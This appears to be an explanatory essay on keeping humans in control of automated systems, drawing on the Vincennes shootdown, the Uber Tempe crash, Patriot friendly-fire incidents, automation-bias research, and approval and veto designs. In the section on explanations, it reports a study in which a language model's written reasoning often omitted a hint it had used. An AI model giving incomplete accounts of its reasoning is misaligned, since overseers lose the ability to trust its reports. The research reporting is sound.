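The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the consoles. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes. The aircraft was heading towards him, had taken off from an airport that the military also used, and didn't answer radio warnings.

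The interface may have contributed to the false identification. An operator used a separate console to query the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radar signals with a code. The console queried a particular range, which didn't automatically follow the selected aircraft. If the operator left the range set to Bandar Abbas, the console could pick up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there. Investigators considered this plausible but couldn't confirm it.

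The large screens that the captain and his senior officers used showed position, course and speed, but could not show live altitude. To check altitude, someone had to look at the smaller readout on a console.

### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

The investigation found that the crew member who kept reporting a descent couldn't have been reading it from his display, which would have shown a climb. A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack may reject information that doesn't fit that expectation. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the lead investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, also pointed to stress and "unconscious distortion of data".

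Cox's explanation gives the system a larger role. The captain asked about the airliner by its track number, 4474. But the computer had matched the airliner with a track from another ship, USS Sides, and now listed it as 4131. It had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. The answer the captain received, "descending" at 450 knots, was correct for that jet.

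If Cox is right, a crew member could have read the screen accurately and still given a disastrous answer. This would fully explain the repeated reports of a descent only if the person making them kept looking at the wrong track. Three others on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, and investigators couldn't tell whether they had concluded this independently.

Inadequate training is a third possible cause. The officer coordinating air defence hadn't completed his formal qualification for the post. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought this weakened a check on the incoming reports. A more experienced officer passed on the report of a descent without looking at the readout in front of him. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes another officer as so unfamiliar with Aegis that he stuck notes on the radar screen.

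Puscas blames an inadequate, overly complex display and too much trust in Aegis. (She writes that the airliner was moving away from the ship, but according to the official record, it was approaching.) Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, maintained that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and separating crucial information from the rest.

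The reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the captain's decision, while Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides also heard the aircraft identified as an F-14, but the ship's captain, David Carlson, saw it climbing, detected no radar emissions typical of a fighter, and concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had better information. Sides wasn't in the gun battle, so comparing the two ships can't isolate the effect of the display, but it does show that someone using a less advanced system could read the important signs correctly.

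Stress and poor design probably made each other worse. A calm operator with a few spare seconds can check an altitude on another screen, but one shouting reports during a battle may never look. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the officials who released the findings promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for their operators.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

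Aegis displayed measurements and left the crew to judge the type of aircraft. Many newer systems recommend an answer, and designers can also display the reasons for it or a confidence level.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested this with people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Software recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. Every participant used three versions of the interface. One showed basic information about the plans, another added the reasoning behind them, and a third also showed the uncertainty. The main recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software lacked outside information such as the commander's intent.

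As the interface showed more information, people became better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Their trust increased, but their workload and response times did not. These results are encouraging, but the software was wrong three times in eight, which gave people an obvious reason to check it. Operators might behave quite differently with a system that fails once a month.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explaining an AI's answers made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Working with the AI improved participants' results, but the explanations did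 not improve them further.

The two results may be compatible. In Mercado's task, people could compare the software's reasons with information it lacked, while Bansal's explanations mostly gave people grounds for agreeing. On the search operator's screen, the description "warm and rounded, like a swimmer" is persuasive but doesn't help her much. "Forty centimetres across, two kilometres up-current of the accident" gives her details she can check and, in this case, a reason for doubt.

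Experiments with language models have had similar results. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to estimate whether a model's answers were correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, again found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

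An explanation can also be inaccurate. One common technique, LIME, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes and lists the features that seem to have mattered. This approximates what the software did, and Puscas notes that it can be unreliable. The reasoning a language model writes out may also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

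### What an 87% label leaves out

Puscas is sceptical about showing an operator that an object has an 87% probability of being a legitimate target. She asks whether 87% is enough to attack and what the other 13% consists of. She also asks whether the display should show "87% certainty" or "13% uncertainty", since the wording may affect the decision.

A percentage can be useful, but only together with the costs of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the warm object is a swimmer, *M* the harm of leaving a real swimmer without a raft and *W* the harm of wasting the raft on a seal. The expected harm of holding back is *p* × *M*, and the expected harm of dropping is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Dropping is better when:

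*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If missing a swimmer is nine times as bad as wasting the raft, the threshold is 1/10, and 87% is far more than enough. Now put a missile in place of the raft. If hitting the wrong object is nine times as bad as letting a real target go, the threshold is 9/10, and 87% is too low. (Both ratios are invented, and many people would set the second much higher.)

The calculation also depends on the percentage being accurate, meaning that about 87 of every 100 objects labelled 87% are swimmers. Software trained on summer pictures might still show 87% in winter but be right only 60% of the time. The screen could warn the operator when conditions differ from those in testing, which may be more informative than the percentage.

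### Do simple displays help or hide?

Accidents like these are a strong argument for simple displays. An operator with a minute to decide can't search through several screens, and Crowe's recommendations after Flight 655 followed the same reasoning. Official guidance on weapons also tends to call for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

Puscas reports that many specialists in cognitive systems engineering object that a simple display hides the machine's complexity from the user without reducing it. When something unusual happens, the hidden part matters, and the operator doesn't know where to look.

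The Strasbourg window supports this objection. It was simple, with two digits and sometimes a decimal point, and the later version was safer because it showed more. The large screens on the Vincennes were crowded with symbols but lacked live altitude. In both cases one decisive fact was missing or hard to read, and counting the items on the screen wouldn't have revealed the problem.

But showing everything isn't a solution either. Explanations can overwhelm people or add work when they have the least time. Puscas also worries that if a system were fully transparent, the blame for any error might fall entirely on the operator, because the relevant fact was somewhere on her screen.

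The search operator needs to know what the machine is about to do, what evidence it is using and when it has left the conditions it was built for. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI system makes decisions, but many interventions don't require that much understanding. The operator can stop a drop when she sees a seal's whiskers, even if she doesn't understand the image software.

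A more defensible way to simplify the display is therefore to put anything that could reverse the decision on the main screen and keep the rest one step away. Designers can't work out what belongs on the main screen by themselves. After the Strasbourg crash, the Commission of Investigation recommended that manufacturers find better ways to predict how users would behave, and that certification include experiments. For the search aircraft, that would mean showing operators seals, out-of-date pictures and swapped track numbers in a simulator, and counting how many rafts they drop.

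## Attention, trust and the time needed to take over

An operator in a simulator expects seals and swapped track numbers because she knows someone is testing her. On ordinary shifts, the search aircraft may fly for weeks without a mistake, and she still has to catch the one it eventually makes. People are bad at watching for rare mistakes, even when the screen shows them everything they need.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

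During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on long patrols missed signals. His test, reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), used a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps. Volunteers had to press a key when the pointer occasionally made a double step. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10% within the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. A telephone call partway through temporarily improved detection.

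The problem gets worse when the thing people are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, as a baggage screener searches for weapons. People missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

People also have less reason to watch a machine that is reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two manual tasks while an automated system monitored for engine faults, some of which it missed. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When they had no other tasks, they caught nearly all of them.

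Researchers call this shift of attention automation complacency. Despite the critical name, the behaviour is fairly sensible from moment to moment, because if a machine is right 999 times in 1,000, a person who checks it every time will find nothing wrong 999 times.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. They install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it works properly.

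The operator also gets less practice, so she has less skill when the machine fails. She needs more than before, because something unusual is probably happening. Bainbridge pointed out that the supervisors of her day had learned their skills by controlling plants manually, which their successors might never do. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

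Evidence since then suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the drop.

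### Better routine work, worse recovery

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether these costs grow with automation. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage. They then compared routine performance, performance after a failure, workload and situation awareness across these conditions.

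More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people recovered less well from failures and were less aware of the situation. These harms were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. This suggests that the search aircraft's operator would cope better with a failure if the software only ranks warm objects than if it also chooses where to drop the raft.

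Jamieson and Skraaning extend their doubts about levels of automation to these results. They think simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, so a pattern found in simple tasks may not hold in a power station. Their study of licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator didn't find the expected trade-off. A professional crew with procedures and alarms is certainly different from a student at a laboratory console. But many people who supervise autonomous machines, such as a driver alone in a car, have no crew or control room.

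### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead someone to act on a false alert, or to do nothing because no alert came. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) links automation bias to two accidents in 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

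An experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right half the time, and participants could switch their answers. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

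People with the least background in AI switched their answers after about 20% of AI recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and more knowledge corrects this.

The curve is plausible, but it measures reliance, not error, because switching was often the right choice. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so there were few people at the expert end of the curve.

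In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, the rates in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong were 8.3% and 18.2%.

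The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, but the surveys were three years apart and the cadets may have tried harder. They scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored 52%, which is about chance.

Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is much weaker evidence. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. It may also include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, because the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. If so, many of the "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) provide clearer evidence of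 aversion. After seeing a forecasting model make mistakes, people became less willing to rely on it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

After an accident, it can be hard to tell whether people trusted a machine too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues count the shooting-down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew discarded correct data from the Aegis combat system, whereas Puscas blames too much trust in Aegis.

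### When to believe the machine

Trust is well calibrated when a person relies on a machine about as much as its reliability warrants. Suppose the search operator and her software each decide whether an object is a swimmer or a seal, and their mistakes are independent. If she is right with probability *h* and the software with probability *m*, then when they disagree, the chance that the software is right is:

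*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

If an operator is right 80% of the time and the software 90%, the software is right in about 69% of their disagreements. If the software's accuracy falls to 60% in winter, that share drops to about 27%. The operator should therefore usually defer to the software in summer and overrule it in winter, even though her skill and the look of the screen have not changed.

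The same formula changes the interpretation of the aircraft experiment. When advice is right half the time, the adviser's chance of being right in a disagreement is 1 − *h*. Based on the practice scores, that chance was 48% when the AI disagreed with the young civilians and 23% when it disagreed with the cadets. Following the AI therefore barely reduced the civilians' accuracy on average, while the cadets had good reason to keep their own answers.

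Trust is harder to calibrate if the software keeps learning after people start using it. Puscas argues that operators of such software will need new kinds of training to keep their expectations accurate, since their earlier experience with it may no longer apply.

### How long a driver needs

Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control after a machine signals for a takeover or fails. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies that had 4,556 participants in total. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

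The mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes the spread among 520 experimental averages, not among individual drivers. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Comparisons within the same studies show what made a difference:

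| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s longer |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s longer |
| A request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
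| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s shorter |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers given more time to take over use more of it, to check their mirrors or settle into position, so a short takeover time isn't always good. Zhang and colleagues note that some fast responses were dangerous, with violent braking or steering. They found no clear effect of age.

The mean takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit because the slowest drivers account for a disproportionate share of crashes. Drivers also varied more in the studies with longer mean times. The means exclude drivers who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and many participants had practised.

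Touching the wheel also takes much less time than understanding the road. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast they were going. Their accuracy about positions improved with clip length up to 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel after 2.7 seconds may therefore be steering before she knows whether the next lane is free.

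According to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers who were trying to notice things around them could be more aware under automation than when driving manually, but those who did other tasks became less aware.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator on the loop in the driver's seat.

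The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the car's software registered | What it told the operator | Where she was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
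| 5.2 | An unknown object, assumed stationary | Nothing | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then switching between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Nothing | Down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, assumed stationary | Nothing | Down |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | Nothing | Down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it | Nothing | Down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle fully in the car's path; an emergency | Nothing, and the car held back braking for one second | Back at the road about 1 second before impact |
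| 0.2 | A collision still ahead; the software planned a gradual slowdown | An audible alert | At the road |
| 0.02 | (no new classification) | Nothing further | At the road, starting to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded its record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

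Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert her. Even after the pause, the software would not brake hard if doing so could only make a collision less severe.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road, without incident. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

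An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer in the driver's seat could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Herzberg was about 107 metres ahead when the software first detected her. At 44 mph, a driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would have travelled 54 metres before braking and about 22 more under full braking, stopping after about 76 metres. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from her.

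The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Streaming a show differs from the lapses of Mackworth's volunteers, who lost concentration while trying to keep watch. But Uber had made complacency more likely by reducing the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. Managers also rarely checked recordings from the camera pointed at the operator, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

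### Testing the remedies

Driver monitoring uses cameras or steering sensors to detect inattention. A live alarm might well have made the Tempe operator look up much earlier. Uber introduced real-time monitoring after the crash, but it also restored the second crew member and lowered the top speed to 25 mph, so its later record doesn't show how much the monitoring itself helped.

Looking at the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits in advance, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

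Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describes conflicting findings from ordinary driving. Some studies reported a marked increase in glances away from the road.

Periodic tasks give people something to do before their attention drifts. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of manual control in each shift, and laboratory results support the idea. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes, and the participants caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. Airport scanners use a related method, inserting fictitious weapons into some images so that screeners see targets more often. The search aircraft could show its operator an occasional fake swimmer, provided that approving one could never release a real raft.

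An operator's task has to direct attention to the right place. Uber's operators recorded unusual events on a tablet, but nothing required the Tempe operator to touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash, and using it would have meant looking away from the road. Handing control back and forth also risks mode confusion.

Training has a clearer effect on how people respond than on whether they keep watching. Drivers in Zhang's comparisons responded a second faster the second time, and the cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from military education. But the Tempe operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalkers and used motorised dummies as pedestrians. Uber also taught operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones.

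Staged warnings begin gently and escalate if the person doesn't respond. This lets a system warn early without braking hard at every false alarm. Sound and vibration seem to work much better than a light. But people adapt to warnings. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, reported on 14 people who drove Teslas for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the alerts.

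A warning still needs to leave the driver enough time to take over. Volvo simulated how its safety system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, would have performed in the Tempe crash. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less than the average takeover time. But it would also have braked automatically 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions and cutting the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Uber kept the system on when it resumed testing. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors to give drivers more time to respond.

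## Approving, vetoing and setting limits in advance

The designers of Volvo's safety system decided in advance what a car would do if its driver ignored a warning, and designers of other autonomous systems have to make the same kind of decision. They can let a person decide just before an action (approval), during a countdown to it (veto) or before the machine sets out (advance limits). Approval and veto differ most obviously when the operator does nothing, as with the life raft, but they also differ when the operator responds slowly or loses contact with the machine.

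### When the operator is silent, slow or cut off

| | Operator is silent | Operator is slow | Link is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The machine doesn't act | The action comes late, or the chance has gone | The machine doesn't act, unless its lost-link behaviour allows it to |
| Veto | The machine acts | The machine acts before her objection arrives | The machine acts, and nobody can stop it |
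| Advance limits | The machine acts within the limits | Her speed makes no difference | The machine acts until the limits run out |

A slow approval can also be dangerous, because the swimmer may have drifted by then from where the picture showed them. Designers can make each approval expire after, say, 30 seconds, so that the operator has to look at a new picture.

In a veto design, the aircraft can stop the countdown when it loses the link, rather than treat the lost link as consent. It then drops the raft only if the operator could have objected. But an enemy could disable a weapon built this way by jamming its link, so a military designer may well reject the idea.

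Approval can be a stronger or weaker check. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish programs that suggest several targets from programs that select one and ask a person to approve it. They want people to choose the targets by default, and would accept yes-or-no approval mainly where planners had identified the targets before the mission or a person had confirmed that there were no civilians in the area. An operator choosing from a list has to compare the options at least a little, but can approve a single suggestion with just a click.

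### Limits on target, area, time and number

Suppose a larger search aircraft carries six rafts and may release them by itself. Before launch, the operator allows it to drop at most two rafts over the next two hours, and only to warm, human-sized objects inside a marked area.

The area limit reduces the number of chances to make a mistake. If there are 0.2 seals per square kilometre and the software mistakes 5% of them for swimmers, the expected number of wasted rafts is:

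- Over 50 square kilometres: 50 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5.
- Over 500 square kilometres: 500 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 5.

A time limit has a similar effect, since new seals keep arriving. The limit on the number of rafts works differently, because the aircraft can waste at most two rafts even if the software mistakes half of all seals for swimmers. A cap on actions is therefore especially useful when nobody is sure how well the software will perform. The drawback is that a swimmer may get no raft because the aircraft has already dropped both for seals.

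For weapons, much depends on the type of target. Boulanin and colleagues are most concerned about weapons that target people, less concerned about those that attack vehicles civilians might also drive, and least concerned about those that can attack only tanks or incoming munitions. A target profile consists of things a sensor can measure, such as heat, weight, speed and shape. But whether the law protects someone from attack depends on what that person is doing, which can change in seconds. A soldier who surrenders, for example, gives off the same heat as before. Programmers might add a rule for white flags, but nobody could then show mercy in a case the rule didn't cover.

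Planners can also mark schools and hospitals as places the weapon must not strike, or keep civilians out of the area. Warning signs and fences around land mines were an early attempt at this. They failed to protect civilians adequately, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

Someone who sets limits in advance decides about a kind of object, usually without knowing which one the machine will find. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject a Dutch proposal under which commanders would exercise control mainly at the planning stage. They think it gives commanders little control over attacks on targets that a weapon comes across after launch, especially among civilians. This objection is much stronger for a weapon that roams a city for hours than for one that searches a square kilometre of empty sea for two minutes, where there is little to find that the planners didn't know about.

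### The last moment to abort

An abort control stops an action that has already begun. It works only up to a certain moment, which comes earlier than the operator might expect:

Last usable moment = time of the effect − delay of the order − time the machine needs to stop

During the 30-second countdown to a raft drop, an operator can have less time to cancel than her display shows. If data and orders each take one second to arrive, including processing, and the release mechanism needs half a second to lock, her order has to leave the console 1.5 seconds before the drop. Her display is also a second behind, so it shows 2.5 seconds at that point. If she presses "cancel" when it shows two seconds, the raft drops anyway. It would be better for the countdown to end at the last moment when she can still cancel.

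Operators can still stop some weapons after launch. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, for example, can abort an interceptor in flight. But an abort control is useful only if the operator discovers the mistake in time.

### A time budget for missile defence

For approval to work, the time available has to be at least as long as all the steps from detection to effect:

*T* ≥ detection + link to the operator + perception + judgement + link to the machine + execution

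Suppose a remotely operated battery defends a port. Its radar first detects a low-flying missile 24 km away, and an interceptor must destroy it at least 3 km away. The missile can therefore travel at most 21 km between detection and interception. These figures are invented but reasonable.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Radar and software detect and confirm the missile | 6 s |
| Data reach the operator | 0.5 s |
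| She takes in the warning | 4 s |
| She judges whether it is right | 10 s |
| Her order reaches the launcher | 0.5 s |
| The interceptor launches (2 s) and flies 3 km (4 s) | 6 s |
| Total | 27 s |

A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, takes 70 seconds to cover the 21 km. The operator has 43 seconds to spare, so a design that requires the operator's approval works well.

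A missile at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in about 23 seconds. Approval would now take almost four seconds too long, and the interceptor would meet the missile only about 1.5 km from the port.

A veto design, in which the battery fires unless the operator objects, would launch in time. The steps that don't involve her take 12 seconds, so the battery can wait about 11 seconds for an objection. The link takes up one of those seconds, which leaves her about 10 for perception and judgement that normally take 14. She might stop an obvious mistake, but she probably can't finish a careful check before the battery fires.

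A single operator can also run out of time when several of the slower missiles arrive together. If she judges them in turn, at 14 seconds each, she can approve interceptors for the first four in time, but not for the fifth.

In this time budget, eliminating the link delay would save only one second. An airborne radar that detected the fast missile at 60 km would give the operator about 63 seconds, which would make approval practical again. Whether there is time for human approval therefore depends on the defender's sensors as well as the missile's speed.

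### Patriot's two modes

The Patriot system can work under either arrangement. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where there may be many friendly aircraft. At first the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because people couldn't carry out the complex steps of such an interception quickly enough. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system. Hawley warned about the human side of such automation in a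 1992 paper, but he couldn't persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more cautious.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists a chain of contributing causes:

- Patriot's software used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They covered missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched them.
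- The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

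The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, possibly because it counts only the final decision. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

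### An approval that nobody meant to give

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. With this improvised arrangement, people had to approve firing instead of only being able to veto it.

Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Either he didn't know that the batteries under his command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, or he forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor searched with its own seeker for a missile, found none, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there, killing the pilot.

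An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't aborted the interceptor. Hawley considered this unfair. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft, because the system had shown them a missile. If he is right, the crew had a working abort control but no clear reason to use it.

The improvised approval was also ambiguous, because the order to make a launcher ready normally meant "prepare" but here also meant "fire". The Strasbourg crew had a similar problem with a number that had two meanings. An approval control should do only one thing, which its label should state.

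### Rare enemies and many friends

Despite these failures, Patriot was good at stopping missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootings amount to one per 20,500 sorties. They also make up 18% of the 11 engagements that US Patriot units carried out. When real enemies are much rarer than friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the alarms false.

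The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but, like its displays and software, was a poor match for this war. It also blamed the friendly-aircraft identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years. It recommended giving operators more control. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing that July had already recommended operating Patriot manually.

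Hawley puts more emphasis on Patriot's automatic mode and crew training. The mode gave crews few points at which they could influence the software's decisions. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but training never covered this. Crews practised fixed drills and became good at them, which made them seem ready for combat. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

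The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but didn't lengthen their training much. Similar errors occurred when the Army tested new software in 2006.

After the second shooting, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission before every shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change.

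### A queue of a thousand recommendations

Patriot crews had too little time, only seconds, to decide. People who review recommendations from software often have far too many to review, even though each one is manageable.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The catch rates below are assumptions.

| | 20 seconds each | 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 83 hours |
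| Share of errors caught | 30% | 90% |
| Errors that get through | 70 | 10 |
| Review time per error caught | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |

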